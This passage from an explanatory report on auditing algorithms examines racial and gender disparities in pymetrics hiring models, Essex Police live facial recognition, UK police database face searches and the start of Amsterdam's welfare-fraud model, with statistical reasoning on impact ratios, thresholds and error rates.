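The estimate remains sound in large samples even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions may not make it more precise. The expert-classified cases must be a random sample of all the cases. An auditor who asks experts to review only the cases that patients complained about would break that condition.

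## A hiring test that looked fair until each job was checked

Hiring tools are easier to audit than chatbots in one respect, because each output is a score or a yes-or-no recommendation that nobody has to grade. But the records are harder to get, because vendors and employers seldom share them. One exception is pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers and twice opened its work to outside researchers. The company paid the first group, which reported in 2021 that the company's safeguards against biased models worked. The second group, which had millions of real results, reported in 2026 that about one in ten of the jobs it could test had a disparity against Black applicants large enough to draw a US regulator's attention. Both findings can be correct, because the two groups tested different things.

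### How pymetrics screened applicants

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and planning ability. The software turned each person's play into a set of numbers and kept them for 330 days, to reuse if that person applied for another job. The models did not receive anyone's name, race or sex.

To build a model, pymetrics asked at least 50 of an employer's current staff in a role to play the same games. It then trained the model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database. Applicants who played like the staff scored high on a scale from 0 to 1. pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers usually rejected the rest without a person looking at them. Positions drew 2,404 applications on average, too many to read them all. Some positions shared a model.

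### The four-fifths rule

US agencies published a test for hiring procedures in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, is a warning sign. Because a small group can fall below that line by chance, auditors also check whether the gap is statistically significant:

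z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the highest selection rate of any group, s₂ is the selection rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are the two groups' numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. A job has an adverse impact on a group if it fails both checks.

A gap can meet one condition and not the other. With only 50 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50 and 35 per cent give a ratio of 0.7 but a z of 1.5. With 10,000 in each group, rates of 50 and 48 per cent give a ratio of 0.96 but a z of 2.8.

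Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. During the investigation, the employer may show that the procedure serves a genuine need of the job.

The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The Justice Department's summary said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment rules, had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them. The commission planned for the change to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. But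 Congress wrote liability for disparate impact into Title VII itself, and according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), that liability is likely to outlast the guidelines. HR Dive notes that applicants who allege discrimination are also suing Workday, another vendor. Auditors can still use the ratio as a measure even if the guidelines are rescinded.

### What the company and its paid auditors tested

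In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said that it removed bias from each of its algorithms to comply with EEOC rules. It compared an AI audit to the safety tests a new car goes through before anyone drives it, and it did run its main test before using a model on real applicants. The company searched for a model that predicted well and passed the four-fifths rule on a test group of past players, typically more than 10,000 people with equal proportions from each racial group and sex. If it could not find one, it did not release a model.

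Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues checked this procedure in the summer of 2020 and described the work in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the auditors kept control of the methods and results. They could publish unfavorable findings after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem.

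The auditors read the code that had produced seven finished models chosen by pymetrics, five of them at random. The company supplied the underlying data for one. The auditors found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as an input. Then they corrupted the employee data, as an employer who wanted a biased model might, but could not get a biased model past the checks. The software would have let a careless data scientist release an untested model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

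The auditors also checked how the software handled skipped games. Some groups skipped games more often than others, and the software filled each gap with the typical value for all players, which might not suit every group. When the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the model's results on the four-fifths test barely changed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

The audit covered less than that verdict suggests. Wilson and colleagues had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance. They also could not establish that the balanced test group resembled the people who apply for a given job, and if the two groups differed, a model could pass the test and still fail in use. They considered this risk limited because pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants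 and replaced those that failed. The audit did not cover that retesting, so this judgment relied on the company's word.

The company's own researchers did publish results from real use, covering 60 models that had screened about 400,000 candidates for 26 North American employers. They reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white candidates. They calculated a ratio for each job but published only averages and standard deviations. The standard deviation for this comparison was 0.10, so a ratio of 0.8 would be only 1.3 standard deviations below the average. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have fallen below 0.8.

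### How combining jobs can hide a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | White rate | Black rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 500 of 1,000 | 60 of 200 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Job B | 300 of 500 | 480 of 800 | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 800 of 1,500 | 540 of 1,000 | 53.3% | 54% | 1.01 |

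Job A has a severe disparity, with a z of 5.2, yet Black applicants do slightly better than white applicants in the combined figures. Four-fifths of the Black applicants applied for job B, which accepts a higher share of applicants of both races, while two-thirds of the white applicants applied for job A. Each group's combined rate depends partly on which jobs its members applied for, and here the difference in their choices offsets the gap in job A.

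The vendor could calculate a ratio for each job and average them, but this would still hide the ratio of 0.60 faced by the 200 Black people who applied for job A. Weighted by the number of Black applicants, the average of 0.60 and 1.00 is 0.92, which is also well above the line.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes another way this can happen. A tool might recommend Black applicants often for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns cancel out in the total, but the warehouse results don't help someone applying for a finance job.

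### Results for each position

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million job applications that pymetrics had screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics had used 555 models for these positions.

With all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule and agrees with the company's earlier analysis. The researchers then applied the rule to each position separately, because selection is judged job by job under US guidelines. Because this required hundreds of tests, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of flags that were false to 5 per cent.

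| Group | Selected, all positions combined | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Same, without the correction | Share of the group's applications that went to flagged positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 75 (8.5%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 136 (17.6%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 46 (6.1%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 17 (1.9%) | 0.82% |

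The flagged positions received almost 40,000 applications from Black applicants and about 115,000 from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group for each job, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Because some people applied more than once, the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one flagged position (30.7 per cent) was higher than the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions.

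The 82 positions are 10.62 per cent of the 772 that had enough data, not of all 1,746. Disparities may have been more common, less common or absent among the other 974.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. The test can produce some disparities by chance because it compares each group with whichever group happened to do best. But this is also true for Hispanic applicants, who were almost as numerous as Black applicants. The researchers could test for adverse impact on Hispanic applicants in almost as many positions, and found it in only six.

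The corrected figure of 82 better describes the vendor as a whole, since roughly 54 of the other flags disappear after correcting for the number of tests. But an employer who checks a single job runs only one test per group and has no reason to correct for hundreds of others. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about regulators, who may choose to investigate particular employers based on the uncorrected result.

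Grouping the positions by occupation also hid most of the disparities. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.8, but 8 of the 48 positions had an adverse impact on them. Architecture and engineering was the only field whose average fell below it, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. That field had no more than ten positions for either group.

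Sex made little difference by itself. Under 2 per cent of positions had an adverse impact on women, and only one position had an adverse impact on men. When applicants were grouped by both race and sex, which was not done in the 2020 audit, 44 per cent of Black women's applications and 35 per cent of Black men's went to flagged positions. These figures are not directly comparable with the 26 per cent for all Black applicants, because dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest group's selection rate, which lowers the other groups' ratios to it.

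### What might have caused the gaps

The games record no obvious sign of race, and the company had tested its models in advance. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that some behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. A friend had pointed out to her that risk, which pymetrics measured with a balloon-popping game, looks very different to someone at the poverty line. Bana also noted that the models learn from a firm's current employees, who may not be diverse. She stressed that the study has no evidence about causes.

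Distribution shift is another possibility. The people who apply for a particular job may differ from the balanced test group in age, education or country, and these differences may vary by race. Retesting live models was meant to catch this, but the later data suggest that it missed some disparities or found them only after many people had applied.

### Limits of the evidence

Only 40 per cent of applicants had reported their race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected, because they could not test positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. That expectation is reasonable for the totals, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if the people who answered scored differently from those who did not.

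The records end in 2022, a few months after another company bought pymetrics, so they do not describe the product employers can buy now. They also include jobs outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule is a convenient benchmark but has no legal force. London was the most common city among applicants.

The study has no data on how well anyone did the job, so it cannot show whether the models chose good employees or rejected people who would have done well, or whether an equally useful model would have had a smaller disparity. It also doesn't record whom the employers hired. Employers may have overruled some recommendations, but the number of applications makes this unlikely for most applicants below the cut.

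There is also little evidence on whether the tool was worse than what employers would otherwise have used. The company's researchers argued that it should be compared with traditional ability tests, on which the gaps between racial groups are often large. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers sent fictitious résumés to large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions. That is lower than 10.62 per cent, but the experiment used a different measure and covered only entry-level jobs, so comparing the two figures is not a valid way to rank the tool against human recruiters.

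The researchers depended on pymetrics for the data but did not need its permission to publish. Under their agreement, the company had 30 days to review a paper and could remove only confidential information. It could also start fixing any problem and have its efforts described in the paper. The researchers still depended on the company somewhat, since it recommended the cutoff of 0.5 and its staff discussed the data cleaning with them. Outsiders were able to test a system in real use because the vendor chose to cooperate. The researchers worry that their results will discourage other vendors from allowing similar tests.

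*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Marketplace (2026) could not reach pymetrics either. The company's earlier approach had some official support, because guidance for New York City's bias-audit law appears to tell vendors to merge data from several employers. A vendor can follow that guidance honestly and still publish a figure that is a poor guide to any one job. Employers who buy the tool may not notice. Bana told Smith that people who read that a product has passed an audit tend to take the finding at face value.

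### Rejection by several employers

When many employers use the same vendor, one person can be rejected by all of them for the same reason. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10 per cent of people who applied for four positions through pymetrics were rejected all four times. As a rough comparison, if each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, the average in the data, only about 3 per cent would have been rejected all four times. Using each position's actual rejection rate, the researchers also found that far more people were rejected every time than chance would produce. But in the experiment with fictitious résumés, such repeated rejection was about as common as chance predicts.

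Reused game results probably explain part of this, since similar models will score the same play in similar ways. Only 522 people applied exactly ten times, and 4 per cent of them, about 20 people, failed every time. 84 per cent of applicants applied just once.

The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants on 495 models. All 939 people with usable results passed at least 52 of them, but a person would have to apply to about 25 related positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Such repeated rejection harms individuals, and it could occur even if every racial group had the same selection rate.

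### Following candidates through an employment agency

The pymetrics records cover many employers but only one step in hiring. A candidate usually goes through several, and small gaps compound. If a group's ratio is 0.9 at each of three steps, every step passes the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined a longer process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. An employer sends a vacancy to the agency, which assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords and uses them to search TalentClue, a commercial platform. The analyst then picks a shortlist from the profiles it returns and sends it to the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022.

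Overall, results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but as with pymetrics, there were differences within smaller groups. For jobs with mid-range salaries, the agency shortlisted women at 0.786 times the rate of men, and the ratio for women aged 46 to 55 was 0.77. The first figure is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is so close to the 0.8 threshold that whether it counts as a failure depends partly on where the threshold is set. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, an estimate based on only 285 records.

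The largest gap was in age. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 per cent of Barcelona's labor force, but the agency's records contained none of them. Galdón-Clavell found this by comparing the records with official labor statistics. Comparing selection rates could not have revealed the gap, because those rates cover only people who became candidates. The complete absence looks more like the result of a rule, or of how the agency kept its records, than of a ranking system that slightly prefers younger people.

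The gap between the agency's shortlisting rates for men and women also narrowed, from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year alone would have described the other poorly.

The data have serious gaps. A quarter of the records lack the candidate's gender. None include skills or work experience, so some of the differences between groups may reflect qualifications. Although the audit is described as end-to-end, the agency did not systematically record what happened after it sent a shortlist to the employer.

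The vendor kept how TalentClue matched and ranked people secret from both the agency and the auditor, and the agency had no record of the profiles that each search left out. Analysts did not have to write down their keywords or their reasons for choosing one candidate over another. The audit could therefore measure inequality in the shortlists but not establish how much came from the software and how much from the analysts.

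## Police facial recognition in the laboratory and on the street

Like pymetrics, a face recognition system gives each person a score and acts on those above a threshold. A live system scans people as they walk past a camera and compares them with a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find. Essex Police, a force east of London, has used such a system from marked vans since August 2024. The Israeli company Corsight makes the algorithm, and Digital Barriers supplies it to the force. Evidence about the system comes from results the supplier provided before the purchase, a laboratory test on recorded street footage, and a university trial during a live deployment.

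### Two kinds of error

The software scores how closely each passing face resembles each photograph on the watchlist. If the best score reaches the threshold, the system alerts an operator, who compares the two images and decides whether officers should approach the person. Essex has kept its threshold at 55 on a scale from 1 to 100, and its watchlists hold about 2,000 photographs.

The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system correctly identifies as they pass. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert. If a group has a high TPIR, the police are more likely to find its wanted and missing members, and if it has a high FPIR, they are more likely to stop its innocent members.

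Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A longer watchlist mainly raises the FPIR, because each added photograph is another one that a stranger might resemble. Even a low FPIR matters, since almost nobody who walks past is on the list. National police guidance suggests keeping the FPIR below 1 in 1,000. At a site where 16,000 people pass in a day, that limit would still allow 16 false alerts.

### What the supplier provided

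*Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the police force's review of how the system may affect different groups, cites two US tests from 2022 that the supplier provided during procurement. One, by the US standards institute NIST, measured how often the algorithm wrongly judged photographs of two different people to show the same person. According to Corsight, the rate was 0.0010 for white men, 0.0007 for Black men, 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women. The assessment describes the gap of 0.0006 between the highest and lowest rates as the smallest of any algorithm tested at the time.

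Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reports that nothing on NIST's website supported that claim. NIST publishes the ratio of false matches between the groups with the most and the fewest. The ratio was 113 for Corsight's algorithm. At least 21 other algorithms had a smaller ratio, and the best had a ratio of 5. Corsight called the facts in the article "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not specify which ones.

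Both sets of figures could be accurate. Corsight's cover four groups, while NIST's ratio covers many combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. Corsight also subtracted one rate from another, and the difference between two small rates is always small. If one group's false match rate is 1 in 100,000 and another's is 1 in 1,000, the difference is 0.00099, although the second rate is 100 times the first.

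NIST told Computer Weekly that the measure Corsight cited concerns one-to-one checks, such as comparing a traveler with a passport photograph, whereas the system in a police van compares each face with the whole watchlist. At a false match rate of 0.001, a person not on a watchlist of 2,000 photographs would have an 86 per cent chance of triggering an alert (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰), if the errors were independent. A usable police system therefore needs a much stricter setting, and a gap between groups measured at one setting may be larger or smaller at another.

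In the other test, by the US Department of Homeland Security, Corsight's algorithm correctly identified 99.8 per cent of people overall and more than 99.3 per cent in every skin-tone group. But according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the test did not compare false matches between groups, so it could not show whether innocent people faced unequal risks. When Corsight advertised itself as "#1 in dark skin" and in several other categories, the department said it did not know what the claim referred to.

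An earlier version of the force's assessment also justified its threshold with a test of an NEC algorithm that Essex does not use. The force ran its own two-day trial in July 2024 with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 45. A trial this short would probably miss an error that occurs once in thousands of passes.

### The test on recorded footage

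Police bodies then commissioned two tests from testers who were independent of Corsight but chosen by the customer's side. For *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, ran the company's software on existing footage from five real police deployments in the summer of 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. During those deployments, 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked past the cameras about ten times each, among the ordinary crowd.

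The watchlist was less realistic than the street scenes. NPL used about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. A list this long produces more errors, which makes differences between groups easier to see. To measure the TPIR, NPL added photographs of the participants, taken to police standards on the same day as their walks, whereas real watchlists can include pictures that are years old.

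At Essex's threshold of 55, the software correctly identified participants on 89 per cent of their walks. The table shows how the error rates changed with the threshold.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.4% | 0.30% | 3.27% | 6.98% | 10.24% |
| 45 | 93.8% | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 5.02% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.00% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 2.67% |
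| 55 | 89.3% | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.18% | 0.33% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With a watchlist of 2,000, the false positive rates would be about 90 times lower. NPL estimates that at a threshold of 55, a watchlist of 1,800 photographs would produce one false alert for every 57,000 people who pass the camera.

The differences in FPIR were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. At 55 they were not, and NPL called the algorithm equitable at that setting. But only seven false alerts remained there, involving two Black people and one Asian person. NPL acknowledges that this is too few to reveal a difference, so the test can't show that the groups' rates are equal either. Black participants had the highest rate at every threshold that produced any false alerts. A high threshold protects people by making false alerts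 rare, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining ones are spread evenly across groups.

NPL also treats a significant difference as acceptable if its effect on people is small enough. At a threshold of 50, NPL projects an FPIR for Black women of about 1 in 375 with 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, and about 1 in 3,700 with 1,800. Only the first rate exceeds the limit in police guidance, so NPL calls the system inequitable with the larger watchlist and equitable with the smaller one, even though the ratio between the groups is the same. This is a reasonable way to judge how much harm a deployment does, but a reader could easily take "equitable" to mean that the groups had equal error rates.

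The rate of correct identifications (TPIR) also varied, from 86 per cent for white men to 94 per cent for Black men at a threshold of 55. NPL tested all six combinations of ethnicity and sex together and found no significant variation. The gap between Black men and white men was 7.8 percentage points, about three times its standard error, but comparing only these two groups overstates the evidence because it picks out the highest and lowest of the six after the results are known.

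Location and weather may account for part of the gap. The TPIR ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on one day in Piccadilly Circus, a significant difference. More Black participants attended on the Piccadilly day than on any other, which would have raised their average even if the software were equally accurate for every group.

### The trial during a live deployment

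Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the system under conditions closer to those in Essex. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past cameras on working police vans in Chelmsford, the county town. At a threshold of 55, the system correctly identified only 50.7 per cent of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

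The system was more likely to identify men than women, and significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. *Algorithm bias halts Essex Police facial recognition trial* (2026) reports a difference of 27 per cent compared with all other participants and 31 per cent compared with white participants. Jennings describes the difference as ten more correct identifications for every 100 people. These accounts do not quite match, because ten percentage points on a base of about 50 per cent is a relative difference of a little over 20 per cent.

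A higher chance of correct identification can be a disadvantage. If equal numbers of Black and white people are wanted for the same offenses, the police will catch more of the Black people. Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that this warranted further investigation. When the police are looking for missing people at risk of harm, the same gap would favor those who are Black.

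The trial also produced six false matches, four of them involving Black participants. According to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, Black participants accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, or 23.8 per cent. If a false match were equally likely in any observation, the chance of four or more involving Black participants would be about 3 per cent. But each participant made about 12 walks, and a person who resembles someone on the watchlist may trigger several false matches. If one person caused two or three of the four, the evidence of a disparity is much weaker. The Cambridge report said the imbalance was unlikely to be due to chance alone, but described the finding as suggestive, not conclusive.

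The force's summaries omit this. Jennings writes that there was no disparity in incorrect identification, and Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, which explains the force's choice of threshold, states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. NPL's results support that statement at a threshold of 55 but not at 50 or below. The Cambridge report's comments on the six false matches do not support it either.

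### Do the two tests conflict?

The difference between TPIRs of 89 and 51 per cent is too large to be chance. NPL's results varied across its five days, which shows that the setting matters, though no day came close to the Chelmsford result. All five days were bright and sunny, while Chelmsford in February has weaker light. The cameras and their positions also differed. NPL asked its participants to walk normally but not to look down at their phones.

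*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) used computer-generated faces and found that blur, low resolution and turned heads raised error rates most for marginalized racial and gender groups. This might help explain why the Chelmsford system recognized women less often than men, but not why it recognized Black participants more often than white ones.

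The two results on race are more similar than they look, because the size of a gap depends on where the threshold falls among people's scores. Suppose people's scores against their own photographs follow a bell curve, and Black people score on average a quarter of a standard deviation higher than white people. If the threshold is near the middle of the curve, as in Chelmsford, many people score close to it, and the difference could raise the TPIR from 45 to 55 per cent. In NPL's footage, most people scored well above the threshold, and the TPIR for white participants was 87.6 per cent. The same difference in scores would raise that to only about 92 per cent, a gap of 4.4 points.

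NPL measured a gap of 3.2 points between Black and white participants, with a margin of error from about −1 to 7.4, so its result is compatible with both the score difference implied by the Chelmsford trial and no difference. Even a relative gap of 31 per cent in Chelmsford would imply a gap of only about six points in NPL's conditions. NPL had more than twice as many participants, but its good images made such a difference harder to detect.

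A few unusually recognizable faces could shift the Cambridge estimate, because the 536 observations of Black participants came from about 45 people if the walks were shared evenly. NPL first averaged each person's walks so that repeated passes would not count as independent evidence.

Wilding and Booth say that excessive training on Black faces is one possible cause of the gap. If an algorithm gives Black people higher scores both against their own photographs and against other people's, a single threshold will produce more correct and more false identifications of Black people. NPL's results for Black men fit that pattern, but its results for Black women do not, because their TPIR was slightly below average while their FPIR was the highest of any group.

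### The pause and the return to the street

Essex Police stopped using the system on 26 August 2025. Jennings attributes the decision to three false alerts in the preceding nine days and, in another passage, to the Cambridge study. The force mentions only the study. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

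The false alerts revealed a problem with watchlist images that NPL's test could not have found, because its watchlist consisted of custody-style photographs. The force had traced its first false alert, in October 2024, to a thumbnail on the watchlist, and had changed the software to reject such files. On 18 August 2025 the software nevertheless accepted a tiny image and matched it to the wrong person. Five days later, a photograph of reasonable quality produced a false alert with a score of 55.19, just above the threshold. Another false alert, which scored 75.46, came from a side view of a missing child. In such searches, police may have to use whatever picture the family can provide. NPL recorded no false alert above 61, but raising the threshold to 63 would not have prevented this one.

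The force has raised the minimum resolution at which the software tries to match a face in live video from 50 to 60 pixels, and it now requires faces on the watchlist to be at least 100 pixels wide. Corsight also changed the algorithm and told the force that this had reduced the disparity in correct identifications. Jennings dates the Cambridge trial to February 2025 and NPL's testing to May, both before the change, so the evidence that the change worked comes from the supplier.

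The force also had to decide whether to keep the threshold at 55. The Cambridge researchers suggested lowering it, which would identify more people and might narrow the racial gap in the TPIR. NPL's results are a reason not to go as low as 50, where the gap in false alerts becomes significant. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, advised the force not to go above 55, because it would then miss dangerous offenders more often. He said a threshold of 51 was possible, but that identifying 1.7 per cent more people was not necessarily worth a 0.23 per cent increase in false alarms.

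That second figure matches NPL's results for a watchlist of 180,000. For a list of 2,000, the increase would be about 0.0026 per cent, or one extra false alert for every 39,000 people. Taylor's conclusion could still be right, because so few passers-by are on the watchlist. On NPL's rates, a deployment that scans 16,000 faces and raises eight correct alerts would produce about 0.15 more correct alerts and 0.4 more false ones. But the comparison is much closer than it would seem to someone who assumed that both figures, 1.7 and 0.23, applied to Essex. It also depends on a false alert rate that does not match the force's records.

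Those records show four false alerts in 76 deployments before the pause. Jennings reports 2.59 million faces scanned, while Essex Police reports "more than 108,000" on its website. The larger number is more plausible, since one deployment scanned 39,401. With 2.59 million scans, there was one false alert for every 650,000 faces, whereas NPL's rates predict about 50 false alerts in total. Essex's crowds and watchlists may contain fewer people from the groups with high false positive rates, and the software may count one passer-by several times.

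Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches* reports 173 alerts from about 353,000 attempted matches in the first 22 deployments, with 143 interventions. The other 30 alerts led to no intervention, so officers may not have confirmed in person that those matches were correct. One entry in the force's deployment list records an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alerts. Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, or the entry may be a mistake.

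Such records cannot answer the question the Cambridge trial raised, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert. The force therefore cannot calculate a TPIR from its deployments. It reviewed past results and found no sign of disparity after alerts, stops or arrests. However, it does not routinely record the ethnic makeup of its watchlists, so if a group accounts for many alerts, it can't tell whether more of the group's members were on the list or the system recognized them more readily. The force has promised quarterly reviews by age, gender and ethnicity, but it would need watchlist data to tell these two explanations apart.

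### Searching the Police National Database

Police use a second tool to look for a suspect after a crime. Investigators take an image of a face from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera and search for a match among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, using an algorithm made by Cognitec. *Summary* (2025), the government's account of NPL's test of this tool, says police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month. The database has offered face searches since 2013 and was upgraded in 2021, but the government did not commission the test until winter 2023. It published the results in December 2025.

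At the setting police used, the algorithm returned the right person in more than 99 per cent of searches for people whose photographs were in the database. According to the government's summary, the algorithm was also more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances", but the summary does not give the rates. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives rates for a lower setting, where the false positive identification rate was 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects. For Black women it was 9.9 per cent.

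| Group | Searches that return a false match, per 1,000 for people not in the database |
|---|---|
| White | 0.4 |
| Asian | 40 |
| Black | 55 |
| Black women | 99 |

The 99 per cent figure does not measure these differences, because it is a true positive identification rate (TPIR), which covers only searches for people whose photographs are in the database.

Police leaders raised the threshold in response to the bias, then lowered it again after forces complained. A higher threshold also removes some correct matches, particularly when the crime scene image is poor, so investigators lose leads. The lower setting restored those leads but produced more false matches, which mostly affected Asian and Black people. The disputed range of thresholds in Essex involved a handful of false alerts, while this decision affected a tool used across the country.

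The official defense is that people check every result. A trained operator compares the images, an investigating officer reviews any match, and police must look for other evidence before they act. These checks should prevent many errors, but they do not by themselves remove the disparity. If reviewers reject 95 per cent of false matches in every group, the rate of false matches that pass review will still be about 137 times as high for Black people as for white people. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be far better at rejecting false matches of Black people than of white people. NPL tested the algorithm, so its results do not show whether they are.

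The checks can also fail. Wilding and Booth report that police arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after retrospective face recognition software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. In Essex, officers approached a member of the public after the false alert of October 2024, although an operator is supposed to compare the images first.

The Information Commissioner's Office asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity" about the bias, Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. The government bought a replacement algorithm and planned to try it in operational use in early 2026. Independent testers found that this algorithm could run at settings with no significant demographic variation. Police reissued their training and guidance on manual checks. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to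 examine the matter, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, and expected the inspection to begin by the end of March 2026.

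## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model before and during its pilot

In 2019, Amsterdam's city government began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Unlike the suppliers in the sepsis, hiring and policing cases, the city had no product to sell. It documented how the model worked, tested it for bias, corrected the worst bias it found and let journalists examine the results. Yet in a live pilot in 2023, the corrected model wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch applicants, whereas the first version had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often. Commercial motives therefore can't fully explain why good results before launch fail to hold in use, although the city had its own reasons to want the project to succeed.

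Until 2007 the city visited the home of every applicant. Caseworkers later chose whom to investigate, but more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). With the model, the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, because recipients have to repay benefits they should not have received.

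Officials also wanted to avoid repeating earlier Dutch failures. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk profiles, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. As Galdón-Clavell notes, a court in The Hague had ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful.

### What the model predicted and how the city judged fairness

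Smart Check estimated whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a category broader than fraud that included significant errors. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out sex, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact contributes to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes.

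Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the methods behind its investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. It gives four measures of how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.
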